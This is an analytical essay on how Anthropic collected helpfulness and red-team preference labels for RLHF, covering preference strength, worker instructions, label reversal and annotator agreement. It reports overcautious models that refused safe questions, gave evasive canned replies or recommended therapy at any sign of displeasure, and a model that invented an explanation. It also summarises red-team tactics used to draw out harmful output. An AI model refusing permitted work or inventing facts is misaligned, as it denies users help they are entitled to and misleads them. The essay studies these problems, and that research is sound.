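In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training on the same Nvidia data. One ignored preference strength, one used margins, and one multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on strength, which is like showing the model a strong preference three times. On RewardBench, a test of whether preference models pick the better reply, the first two methods both scored 91.5 and the third scored 92.7. Multiplying the loss also scored highest when the researchers started from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

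A gain of 1.2 points is modest, and RewardBench has problems. Nvidia's researchers stopped using it in a later paper because the top models were already scoring close to the maximum and some questions contained clues to the answer. In the maths questions, for example, right and wrong answers were in different formats.

That later paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), presents more than 40,000 comparisons. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response was much better) to 3 (the second was much better). They couldn't choose zero, but they could mark both responses as invalid. They also had to write a short justification.

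Three to five people judged each pair independently. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the pair if those were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. A pair could average zero if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, and the researchers didn't train on those pairs. For the remaining pairs, they multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference.

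Anthropic and Nvidia both kept near-ties out of training, but Anthropic counted a pair as a near-tie when one worker found the two replies hard to separate, and Nvidia did so when several people's scores cancelled out. Nvidia's annotators also did not write the conversations and judged only the last reply in each, so their choices did not affect how the conversation went.

The extra annotators make a large difference to how far anyone can trust the strengths. In the 2024 dataset, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large differences more than small ones. The raw scores reached only 0.489. After the researchers removed outlying scores, pairs with wide disagreement and pairs with an average of zero, the figure was 0.878. (Removing disagreements is bound to raise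 a measure of agreement, so the second number flatters the annotators.)

In the 2025 data, annotators from the company Scale AI most often gave scores near −2 and 2, while those from another company, Translated, gave more scores close to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments. But Scale AI had also supplied the 2024 annotators, whose scores clustered around zero, so the company can't be the whole explanation. Their other suggestion, that the prompts differed, fits both datasets better.

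Anthropic probably lost little by using preference strength only as a filter. Others who made more use of it gained at most a point or two, and Nvidia got its gain from averaged and heavily filtered scores, while Anthropic had only a single button press from one worker, who on Mechanical Turk had a reason to hurry.

### Newer ways to learn from strength

More recently, researchers have tried to avoid choosing margins or multipliers by hand. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has a principled reason for counting a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. Such numbers also need adjusting whenever a developer changes the scale.

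Their alternative is to let the training procedure find the boundaries between the levels. Imagine a line of possible score gaps, with "slightly better" covering one stretch of it and "better" the next. The model learns the scores and the boundaries together. If the boundaries of "better" are $a$ and $b$, the predicted chance that an annotator gives that label is

$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-d)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

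With boundaries at 1 and 3, a gap of 2 gives a 46% chance of "better", 27% for the stronger labels and 27% for the weaker ones. Training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the label the annotator chose.

Afsharrad and colleagues found that this method matched or beat margins and multipliers on several tests. It also predicted the strength of people's preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. That is a generous standard, since a prediction of "better" counts as a success if the annotator said "slightly better" or "much better". The method also assumes that one set of boundaries fits every annotator, which is doubtful if some are much more emphatic than others.

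*ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require a preference scale. It infers the strength of a preference from signals such as response time, assuming that people choose faster when the difference is obvious. Response times are noisy because long replies take longer to read and some people read slowly, so the method ranks comparisons against each other locally instead of treating the times as direct measures of strength.

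The time workers took to choose would be hard to interpret in Anthropic's case. A Mechanical Turk worker might choose quickly because reply A was clearly better, or because they wanted to finish the conversation and start another.

### Whether a different screen gives better labels

All these methods take the worker's choice as given. Another approach is to change the screen so that people choose more carefully. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

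Their interface uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to break each reply into short claims. It prints the less relevant claims in paler grey and draws links between similar claims in the two replies. The full text remains available. The researchers recruited 160 native English speakers on Prolific, who made five comparisons with this interface and five with an ordinary one that showed only the two replies.

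Participants picked the "correct" reply 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one. The improvement was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among the 138 participants who weren't completely certain of their answers. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface.

The result would be unlikely if the interface had made no difference, but it is less reliable than one might expect with 160 participants. The experiment used only ten pairs of replies, and a different ten could have produced a different result. With five comparisons on each screen, the gain is about one extra correct choice for every four participants.

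The bigger problem is that Shi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the label in Anthropic's dataset, which came from one worker's choice during one conversation. That worker had asked the question and knew what they wanted, so their choice is a sensible reference point, but it doesn't establish which reply was more helpful. The experiment shows that the new interface brought participants closer to the original worker's choice, but not whether the participants or the worker chose well.

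The researchers also picked pairs that suited the interface, leaving out replies shorter than five sentences, pairs whose replies differed greatly in length, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. The average reply in Anthropic's public helpfulness data is only about 65 words, by a rough conversion from Meta's count, so breaking such short replies into claims may not be worth the effort. Several participants preferred the ordinary screen for simple questions, and one found the extra information distracting.

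An extra eighteen seconds per comparison would have added about 590 hours of work over 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, costing around $12,000 at the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid its Upwork red-teamers. That expense might be acceptable for long factual answers. For a message to a grieving friend, the money would probably be wasted, because Shi and colleagues say their interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence.

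## What the written instructions told workers to reward

Bai and colleagues write that they largely let workers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful, which they later describe as relying on common sense, but they gave workers more guidance than this suggests. Everyone saw a pop-up with basic instructions, and the helpfulness task also linked to a longer page with worked examples. The researchers talked to the select workers on Slack every day, discussed difficult cases as they came up, and partway through the project sent them a message with ideas to try.

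### The pop-up

The file jareddk posted on GitHub contains the full 2021 pop-up for the helpfulness task. Bai and colleagues also print the 2022 pop-ups, but call them "modified versions" of what workers saw and don't explain the changes.

The 2021 text is about 220 words long, and a quarter of it is sample tasks. Only one short sentence covers the choice between replies. The text also includes an invitation for workers to tell the AI directly if it makes a mistake, which was useful because it would have produced some conversations in which the model had to recover from an error.

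The pop-up gives no full definition of "helpful", but partly defines it by telling workers that "lying isn't helpful". Without that instruction, a worker relying on intuition might judge a comforting lie more helpful than the truth when, for example, a user asks whether their first novel is ready to send to publishers and it plainly isn't.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the researchers reasoned that people value honesty, so an assistant that is truly helpful and harmless will also be honest. In practice, they kept honesty as a separate aim because they thought it was important and distinct enough to need its own attention.

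Bai and colleagues think the rule probably helps explain why RLHF improved their larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This is plausible, but most people would choose a true answer over a false one even without the rule, if they could tell them apart. Bai and colleagues didn't collect labels from workers who hadn't seen the rule, so they can't say how much it contributed.

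The sample tasks may not have had much influence. One of the eight was fixing a bug in JavaScript, yet Bai and colleagues say they never instructed workers to test the model's coding abilities and the data contains few conversations about code. Either Anthropic had dropped the example by 2022, or the researchers don't count a suggestion as an instruction. They also doubt that many of the workers knew much about coding, which may help explain why so few conversations were about code.

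### A new dog and a flight to Atlanta

On the linked page, headed "Advanced Instructions", Anthropic asked workers to consider whether a reply was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help, either immediately or by getting information that would make it easier to help later. It then went through possible replies to two requests.

In one of them, the user has just got a dog, already has a cat, and wants to know how to introduce them. Bai and colleagues reproduce five replies with Anthropic's comments, which come to this:

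| Reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the pets cute and asks for a more detailed description | Friendly but indirect | The assistant can start helping without the description |
| Gives a link to a website with "great advice" | Suspicious | The assistant has no internet access and often invents websites |
| Claims that 70% of owners with several pets have this problem, and recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal | Bad | The advice is wrong, the statistic is made up, and the tone is overconfident |
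| Claims to have three cats, two dogs and a son called Cody, who recommends introducing the animals slowly | Bad | The assistant has no pets and no son |
| Recommends introducing the animals slowly, giving each a safe space, and seeing a professional if there are serious problems | Good | The advice is correct and suitably humble |

The last two replies give much the same advice. Someone who followed Cody's recommendation would probably do fine, and the family anecdote might even make it more persuasive, but Anthropic called the reply misleading and dishonest. Honesty therefore mattered even when replies were not equally useful, since a lie could spoil a reply whose practical advice was sound.

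In the other example, the user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. One reply quotes $317 for October 8. Anthropic called this terrible and told workers never to reward such behaviour, because the assistant had no access to fares, the current date or the user's travel dates.

Anthropic's instructions used a question about ticket prices as an example. In one reply, the assistant says only that it can't search the internet and so can't help. Workers were to prefer this honest refusal to a reply that invented a price. Anthropic considered the refusal good, but thought it better to admit the limitation, recommend a search engine and add that the tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars.

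The preferred reply mistakenly bases its estimate on a distance of roughly 2,000 miles, when Dallas and Atlanta are about 720 miles apart. Anthropic praised the reply on the same page where it warned workers to be "very careful" not to reward falsehoods. The error hardly affects the estimate, but it shows that readers can easily miss a wrong number when everything around it sounds modest and sensible. If the people writing the instructions missed it, a worker with a financial reason to hurry would probably miss many more.

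These examples also give little guidance on choosing between two replies, which was the workers' task, because Anthropic mostly commented on replies one at a time. For example, the story about Cody contains useful advice and a lie, while the question about the cute pets is harmless but wastes a turn. Anthropic criticized the lie much more harshly than the wasted turn, so a worker who had read its comments would probably choose the question. The worker could also press a button near the middle, as Anthropic advised when both replies had serious problems.

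### What counted as a good reply

Together, the two examples and the advice around them give a fairly clear picture of the assistant that Anthropic wanted workers to reward:

- It doesn't invent facts, statistics or websites.
- It doesn't claim to have a human life, or to be able to look something up or ask a colleague.
- It gets to the point and asks questions only when the answers would help.
- It is humble, especially about important or sensitive questions, and suggests expert advice for those.
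- It is polite and friendly, never condones obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and politely refuses highly inappropriate requests.

Some of these standards are much easier to apply than others. Anyone can tell that an AI doesn't have a son, but finding out whether 70% of pet owners have a particular problem takes a search. Anthropic tried to make links easier to judge by telling workers that the assistant had no internet access, which gave them a reason to distrust a link before clicking on it. Workers still often preferred replies with broken links, so either many of them hadn't read this advice or it didn't change their habits.

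Other standards depended on workers' taste. Anthropic wanted empathy for someone in a difficult personal situation and a concise answer for someone with a practical question, but many requests call for both. A person asking how to cancel their late father's phone contract needs a list of steps and perhaps a kind word first. The page told workers to use their "overall judgment", which is reasonable, but two sensible workers could follow that advice and choose different replies.

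In their own notes from 2021, the researchers went further. They wanted the assistant to redirect ill-informed requests, such as a plan to build a website in assembly language, which is far too low-level for the job. They also wanted it to be calibrated, so that when it expressed 80% confidence it would be right 80% of the time. A worker can't judge calibration from one reply, so it makes sense that Anthropic asked workers to look out for overconfidence instead.

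The largest difference concerns harm. According to the 2021 notes, the assistant should avoid being offensive or discriminatory, even through subtext. It should recognise disguised attempts to get help with something dangerous, and be careful when giving advice that could have serious consequences. The notes also acknowledge that people in different cultures disagree about what is harmful.

The published excerpts from the workers' page include the advice about sensitive questions but omit most of the rest. Workers learned that the assistant should refuse something "highly inappropriate", but they were given no examples. They had to decide for themselves whether something like a cruel joke about a politician or a request for help reading a partner's messages would count.

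### Suggestions over Slack

The Slack message was mostly a list of things for select workers to try. For the helpfulness task, the researchers suggested asking the model to summarise a text in exactly two bullet points, or to rewrite a Reddit post in the style of a *New York Times* article. Workers could also paste in a long document and ask questions about it, or have the model write something one paragraph at a time and request specific edits.

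These ideas would have changed the data by encouraging requests that workers might not have thought of, many of which made the replies easy to check. If a worker asked for exactly two bullet points and one reply had three, the worker could choose the other on that basis alone. For length, the researchers explicitly told workers to ask for either a very short or a very thorough answer and to reward the model for following the request.

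Some of the suggested requests were also meant to teach the model something. The instructions suggested that workers ask the model whether it had a family and encourage it to admit that it was an AI, which is the same rule as in the Cody example. They also suggested asking for help with tasks that only seemed bad, such as making an angry email full of swear words friendly. The researchers wanted these cases to help separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Cleaning up the email is a good thing to do, and a model that refuses because of the swearing has misunderstood the request.

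For the red-team task, the message suggested tricks, including pretending that the AI had given advice the day before about robbing a bank. It also broadened the idea of harm well beyond crime and insults. Workers were to treat the AI as a human friend with a shared past, or assume that it had abilities it lacked, and see whether it corrected them. They were also to ask nonsensical questions, such as why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta, in the hope that the model would learn to contradict them.

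The finished model could object to nonsense questions, at least sometimes. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, a question OpenAI had used with InstructGPT, it replied that the user must have misunderstood. It then described sock-eating as an internet meme in which people posted pictures of themselves mocking new-age spirituality, an explanation it seems to have made up. Bai and colleagues don't trace the reply to the Slack message, and the model may have learned to object in some other way.

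The most surprising suggestion in the Slack guidance was to ask for vital information and "view factual inaccuracy as harmful". Suppose a worker asks how long cooked rice is safe at room temperature. Reply A confidently says all day, and reply B says a couple of hours at most. Neither is rude or helps anyone commit a crime, so a worker with an ordinary idea of red-teaming might not see either as more harmful. Under the guidance, A is clearly more harmful. The worker would pick A, and the researchers would reverse the label to train the preference model to score B higher, so the harm data could also teach accuracy.

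But the researchers added that workers could instead "just view confident inaccuracy as harmful". Workers could apparently choose between this narrow version of the rule and the broad one. If reply A had said "I'm not certain, but I think it's fine all day", it would have been harmful under the broad version but acceptable under the narrow one.

This wider idea of harm may also have affected few of the labels. The researchers sent the message to select workers, while the wider pool did mainly red-team tasks. About 95% of the red-team comparisons used replies from the earliest kind of model. If the researchers sent the message after collecting those comparisons, it could have affected only the remaining 2,000 or so.

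### How much of this reached the workers

Bai and colleagues don't report how many workers opened the linked page, how carefully they read it, or whether it changed their choices. Mechanical Turk workers who spent time reading it earned less unless it also made them faster. The paper also doesn't say when the page was written or whether it was revised, so some of the early labels could come from people who had only the pop-up.

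The daily Slack discussions are harder still to assess, because nobody outside the project knows what the researchers said. If a worker asked whether a reply should lose out for one small error, and a researcher answered in front of the whole group, around 30 people would have learned a rule that appears in none of the published instructions. Their labels would then be more consistent but also less independent, which weakens the case for relying on the wisdom of the crowd, since a crowd's mistakes tend to cancel out only if its members make different ones.

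The 2021 tests had already given some reason to think that simple instructions weren't enough. Workers' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, but barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally capable, and suspected that the workers, who had "only" some simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly, couldn't perceive the difference. The fuller guidance of 2022 might have been a response to this, although Bai and colleagues don't say so. It would have been fairly easy to test the effect of that guidance by giving the linked page to half of the workers and comparing their choices with the other half's on the same pairs of replies.

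### Free to decide, or following a standard?

Other researchers have mostly taken at face value Anthropic's description of its approach as hands-off. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes collections in which workers extend the designers' judgment from those in which workers' judgments serve as evidence. It puts Anthropic's collection in the second group, citing the loose definitions and how Anthropic chose workers.

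*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the facts similarly but is much more critical. It argues that Anthropic's approach signals a lack of commitment to clear guidelines, and that relying on workers' interpretations without a strong ethical framework could lead to inconsistency and weaker standards.

Both papers quote the sentence in which Bai and colleagues say they don't aim to define "helpful" and "harmless". The linked page suggests that Anthropic did partly define "helpful". When it told workers never to reward an invented fare, it was asking them to apply a decision it had already made, not to provide evidence about what people find helpful. A worker who sincerely preferred the Cody story and chose it would have been making a mistake by Anthropic's standards.

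*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) derived its instructions for people comparing dialogue replies from those of Bai and colleagues. This shows that the instructions were definite enough for another group to use as a written standard, though not that Anthropic's own workers used them that way.

On honesty, workers had a short written standard with reasons and examples. On tone, length and detail, they had a few hints and probably followed mostly their own taste. A label favouring a warmer reply is therefore reasonable evidence of what a worker liked, while a label against a made-up statistic may only show that the worker remembered the instructions. The critics' complaint is strongest on harm, where the published guidance for the helpfulness task is little more than a request for good manners and polite refusals.

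### What fuller guidance on harm looks like

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) had people compare answers to questions from Anthropic's dataset, and gave them much more detailed instructions than Anthropic gave its workers. The instructions listed physical, psychological and social harm to people, and damage to property, the environment and important institutions. They also warned against bias towards particular groups and put being truthful and harmless ahead of being helpful.

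Anthropic had less need for an order of priority because it mostly kept the two aims in separate tasks. But the 2024 instructions also covered refusals, which turned out to matter a great deal for Anthropic. Under them, a model should refuse a harmful request, and a refusal with an explanation was better than one without. Without such a rule, a worker has no particular reason to prefer a thoughtful explanation to "I can't answer that", since both are harmless.

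Anthropic's researchers reached the same conclusion later in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report that their earlier assistant often gave evasive, canned replies to sensitive questions. They write that they had "simply asked" workers to choose the more harmless response, and that this probably produced a lot of data favouring evasiveness. For new tests comparing models, they told workers to choose the more nuanced, open and thoughtful reply when two were similarly harmless.

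In the April paper, a model trained to be both helpful and harmless scored much higher on harmlessness than one trained only to be helpful. Under the new instructions, the lead was much smaller, as one would expect. The harmlessness score of the model trained for both aims even fell late in training. The researchers suspect this was because the model was becoming more evasive and workers now counted that against it.

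This is the closest thing to a test of how much the wording mattered, and it suggests that one extra rule can change which model looks safer. It isn't a clean test, because the researchers had also improved the underlying models and switched from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to workers from another company, Surge AI. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues mention another possible cause of the original evasiveness. Workers in the red-team task chose the more harmful reply at every turn, so they rarely got to show the model a good answer to a harmful request.

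## The red-team task: choosing the more harmful reply

Workers on the red-team task used almost the same chat window as those on the helpfulness task, but they tried to make the model misbehave and chose the more harmful reply.

### Five conversations to a set

In the pop-up, headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", Anthropic told workers that the project was confidential. It said it had designed the assistant to be helpful, but that the workers' goal was to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Ganguli and colleagues gave workers a few example topics, otherwise relied on their creativity, and asked them to avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation.

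Before sending the first message, each worker wrote a short description of how they planned to attack the model. The researchers wanted this step to encourage creativity and focus. It also left a record of the worker's intent, which helps when the first message looks innocent.

The researchers suggested four turns but didn't enforce a strict limit, and most conversations had between one and four. At the end, the worker rated their own success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). The ratings clustered at the two extremes, with more at 0, and by the workers' own account about 35% of attacks succeeded. (When other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, they often disagreed about which attacks had worked.)

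The five conversations in a set were usually on five different topics, and workers could then do another set. The researchers assigned models at random and didn't tell workers which one they had. Of the 38,961 conversations, 17,739 were with the 52-billion-parameter model that followed Anthropic's written prompt, because the researchers needed those conversations to train the preference model.

Anthropic warned workers that they might see upsetting material and told them to choose only topics they could tolerate. It suggested taking breaks, going for a walk or having a cup of tea with a friend, and Bai and colleagues say they frequently invited people to switch to the helpfulness task. Ganguli and colleagues report that red-team workers enjoyed the job. But their detailed figures on workers' feelings come from 15 Upwork workers who were paid hourly to review finished conversations, so they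 are weak evidence of how the Mechanical Turk workers who carried out most of the attacks felt.

### Why workers picked the worse reply

Ganguli and colleagues give two reasons for showing workers two replies and asking them to choose the more harmful one. The second reply gave workers twice as many chances to catch bad behaviour, and their choices produced pairs labelled by harm, which the researchers could use to train a preference model.

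If each reply has a 1% chance of being bad, two independent replies give a 1.99% chance that at least one is bad, almost exactly double. If each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one is bad rises to 36%, a little less than double.

Both are reasons for showing two replies, but neither requires the worker to pick the more harmful one. A worker who picked the less harmful reply would still see the other, and the label would still record which was more harmful.

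Choosing the more harmful reply changes the rest of the conversation. If each reply has a 20% chance of being bad, a worker who always keeps the worse of two continues from a bad reply 36% of the time. One who always keeps the better continues from a bad reply only when both are bad, which is 4% of the time. This difference matters to the reason Bai and colleagues give, which is that they wanted workers to be able to "fully trick and exploit" the models. That suited other research they were doing on harmful behaviour. Continuing from the worse reply makes sense if the aim is to find faults, since some appear only after a few follow-up questions.

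It is easy to miss that workers chose the more harmful reply. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which used this data to train a preference model, describes them as choosing "the more harmless of a pair". The labels are the same either way, because Anthropic marked the less harmful reply as the better one. But the description leaves out that workers did not choose the reply marked as better, and that the conversation continued with the more harmful one.

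### Harm without a definition

Ganguli and colleagues let workers decide for themselves which reply was more harmful. They did not define "harmful", which they call a "complex and subjective concept".

The words in the pop-up could easily conflict. Suppose a student asks for help copying a classmate's essay. Reply A calls the student a lazy idiot and refuses, while reply B cheerfully explains how to reword the essay so the teacher won't notice. Reply A is more obnoxious, but reply B probably does more harm. Two conscientious workers could choose differently, and the researchers would have no basis for calling either wrong.

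Workers also had very different ideas of what a harmful conversation was. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's public data and sorted the red-team prompts into ten groups. Most concerned topics such as racism, violence, theft, drugs or invasions of privacy, but one group was irrelevant. One worker asked whether time flows only forwards and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes.

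Chehbouni and colleagues object that the data has no severity labels, so a comparison about alphabet soup counts as much in training as one about a serious crime. This is a fair complaint, but severity labels might not have been easy to get. Ganguli and colleagues tried asking workers how harmful the replies were and how easily someone could act on them, and saw no clear signal in the answers.

A written definition wouldn't necessarily have made the labels reliable either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form an opinion only when asked for one, especially about values. They studied two datasets used for RLHF and found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The same check can't be run on Anthropic's data, because only one worker judged each pair.

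The best argument for the open instructions is that they let workers find problems the researchers hadn't thought of. Reviewers who tagged 1,000 conversations using a list of 20 topics often chose "Other", which suggests that a fixed list would have missed a lot. Some workers tried to draw out misinformation in subtle ways, and a small group of attacks concerned cruelty to animals.

The workers' attacks left large gaps. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get the model to write malicious code, although it had learned some programming. In their own informal tests, they also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the workers' data. They could have suggested code in the instructions, but chose to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity, and they admit that they don't know how prescriptive to be.

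### Recycled attacks and specialist questions

Some workers saved time by writing a template that asked for an insulting term beginning with a particular letter, then changing the target and the letter to produce each new attack. These attacks form their own cluster on the map of topics that Ganguli and colleagues published.

Payment per task encouraged workers to reuse templates, since writing five original attacks took longer and earned no more. The researchers asked for one topic per conversation, and each set usually covered five topics, but changing one word in a template might have been enough to make a topic look new.

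Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many conversations came from templates, but the repetition makes the dataset less varied than its size suggests. A fiftieth request for an insult adds little to a preference model's training. Because each comparison has equal weight, a worker who uses a template fifty times also has fifty times the influence of someone who tries an unusual attack once.

The researchers also worried about attacks that workers lacked the knowledge to judge. In some, workers asked for instructions for making weapons or illegal drugs, and it takes some knowledge of chemistry or engineering to tell whether a reply would work. A worker without that knowledge may well label a long, confident, wrong reply as more harmful than a short, accurate one because it sounds more dangerous.

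This mistake may not matter much for training a safe assistant, because the assistant should give neither set of instructions. It matters more when researchers use the workers' ratings to judge how dangerous a model is, since a worker might give an attack a 4 when the model produced only convincing nonsense. Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in outside organisations with the right expertise, or letting workers mark attacks that need an expert to evaluate them.

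### A nasty note to a neighbour

A mild, invented conversation illustrates the effect of always keeping the worse reply. A worker writes that they plan to get the AI to be cruel about a neighbour who sings in the evenings. They ask the AI to help write a note, then to make it meaner, then to sign it with someone else's name, and finally to advise them on where to leave it.

| Turn | Reply the worker chose as more harmful | Reply that the reversed label marks as better |
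|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sarcastic note saying that her singing frightens the cat | A polite note asking her to finish by nine |
| 2 | Tells her that the whole street laughs at her | Tells her that she is tone-deaf |
| 3 | Signs the note with another neighbour's name | "Sorry, what do you mean?" |
| 4 | Pin it to the noticeboard | Leave it on her car |

The first comparison teaches the preference model something useful, since a polite note is better than a sarcastic one. But the worker keeps the sarcastic note, and the conversation gets worse from there. At turn 2, the model learns that one insult is better than another. At turn 3, it learns that failing to understand a request is better than forging a signature, which is true but sets a low standard for a good reply.

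A good assistant might have refused to sign the note with someone else's name, said that the note was already too cruel a response to the singing, and offered to help write a friendlier one. Bai and colleagues call this sort of assistant a "hostage negotiator" because it explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the person out of it.

If the model had produced a good refusal, the worker would have chosen the more harmful reply, and reversing the label would have marked the refusal as better. But the conversation would have continued from the harmful reply, so the data would have no example of how the assistant should handle the next message after a good refusal. The data would also rarely include comparisons between two good refusals, which a preference model needs to learn which one is better.

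Training on this comparison alone can't fill this gap, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss is 0.13 if the preference model scores "tone-deaf" at −2 and "the whole street laughs at her" at −4, and it is still 0.13 if the scores are 4 and 2. Both insults can therefore score well, as long as the first scores higher than the second. Other comparisons can push both scores down, but only if they pair insults like these with something better.

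### Replies that won by default

Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how often this happened in the real data. They took a random 10% of the 42,000 red-team comparisons they studied and sorted the reply marked as less harmful into one of three categories:

| Reply marked as less harmful | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, confusion, repetition or a request for more information | 44.5% |
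| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

By this count, only about one winning reply in eight was a good example of how to handle a harmful request. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers sorted the replies themselves and judged each one only once. They also counted a reply as acceptable only if the model refused or explained the harm. A sensible answer to the question about alphabet soup might not have qualified, so the true share of good replies may be somewhat higher.

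Anthropic asked workers to choose the more harmful reply, so they chose a toxic reply over a failed one, "Sorry, what do you mean?" The researchers then reversed the label, which made the failed reply the preferred one. Chehbouni and colleagues incorrectly write that the workers preferred the failed reply, but no worker had said it was good.

Earlier in the project, many of Bai and colleagues' RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The researchers think they had trained these models too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A model could probably score very well on red-team prompts by writing something like "I can't answer that". This is much easier than learning to be helpful, because the model only has to recognise harmful requests.

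Collecting more red-team comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have solved this. If a flat refusal is the least harmful reply in the data, a model that has learned to refuse can't learn a better reply from those comparisons. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF.

### When the two datasets disagree

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between the two tasks by training preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture in steps of 10% from all helpfulness data to all red-team data. A model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

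A preference model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50% here, by chance. To score much lower, it must have learned something that the red-team labels consistently contradict. A model trained only on helpfulness has learned to give higher scores to replies that do what the user asked. In the third turn of the conversation about the neighbour, it would probably score the forged signature above the confused question, which is the wrong choice according to the red-team label.

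A model trained only on red-team data may learn that vague replies usually beat detailed ones, and so score "Sorry, what do you mean?" above good instructions for descaling a kettle.

Preference models trained on both kinds of data did much better. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first identify the kind of request, then score the replies accordingly. Larger models were better at this. When the researchers increased the weight on red-team comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

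This approach works badly if a model sorts requests by superficial clues. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team data than in the helpfulness data, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness data. They trained three older models directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. One, GPT-2 Large, refused 0.1% of safe questions after training on helpfulness data alone and 33.7% after training on both datasets. It refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people.

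When the researchers removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's overall refusal rate on safe questions fell to 23.2%. A second model also improved, but the third got slightly worse, so these words explain only part of the problem. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would also count some replies in which the model was merely confused. All three models had fewer than 3 billion parameters. Given Bai and colleagues' results, a much larger model would probably be better at telling a harmless question about a group from an attack on it.

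Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues, and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They complain that other researchers treat this trade-off as an inevitable result of making models safe, when it may come from poor data or crude objectives. Bai and colleagues expect some of the trade-off to be real, since a cautious assistant will sometimes hold back useful information, but they blame part of it on their own decision to have workers choose the worse reply.

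Anthropic's researchers advise others who want to train harmless assistants to have workers mostly choose the better reply, even while attacking the model. This would produce more examples of a model returning to good behaviour under pressure, but would make it harder for workers to elicit its worst behaviour.

In early versions of the task, Bai and colleagues noticed that workers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply, which often led to errors in the data. A worker trying to get the model to write a cruel note about a neighbour, for example, would have to undo their own progress at every turn. The researchers therefore concluded that they would need to write clearer instructions.

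## How far workers, researchers and reviewers agreed

Anthropic's researchers looked at agreement by comparing some of the workers' choices with their own, having workers review each other's conversations, and paying reviewers to reread red-team attacks. They did not use agreement to decide which workers to keep.

### Researchers against workers

Bai and colleagues later picked a reply in each of about 320 comparisons from the test set. Their picks matched the workers' about 63% of the time; random picks would match about 50% of the time. The researchers call the agreement "poor" compared with similar projects.

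The researchers also ran preference models on the same comparisons. The models matched the workers best, as expected, since the researchers had trained them to predict workers' choices. The largest model also matched the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, but with only 320 comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

Bai and colleagues suspect that they drew a poor sample. The preference model's accuracy was several percentage points lower on these comparisons than on the full test set, so the comparisons were probably harder than usual or labelled less carefully. A new sample might have given a higher figure, but they don't report drawing one.

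Agreement was higher in other projects. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time after screening, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts, labellers agreed with researchers about 77% of the time.

But OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the same kind of comparison. On the hardest comparisons, between two summaries by a single RLHF model, they agreed about 65% of the time. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

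The 65% may be the fairest figure to compare with Anthropic's 63%. In about three-fifths of the data Anthropic sampled from, the context-distilled model wrote both replies. In most of the rest, a preference model had picked the best replies from a batch, which probably made them even harder to tell apart.

Bai and colleagues don't discuss how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with each other, which would help in judging the workers' agreement with them. A rate of only 65% would mean that workers agreed with a researcher nearly as often as another researcher would have, while a rate of 90% would mean that workers missed a lot that the researchers could see.

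### What the 63% could mean

A sample of 320 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 58% or 68%, even if the sample was fair. The margin is wider if several comparisons came from the same conversation.

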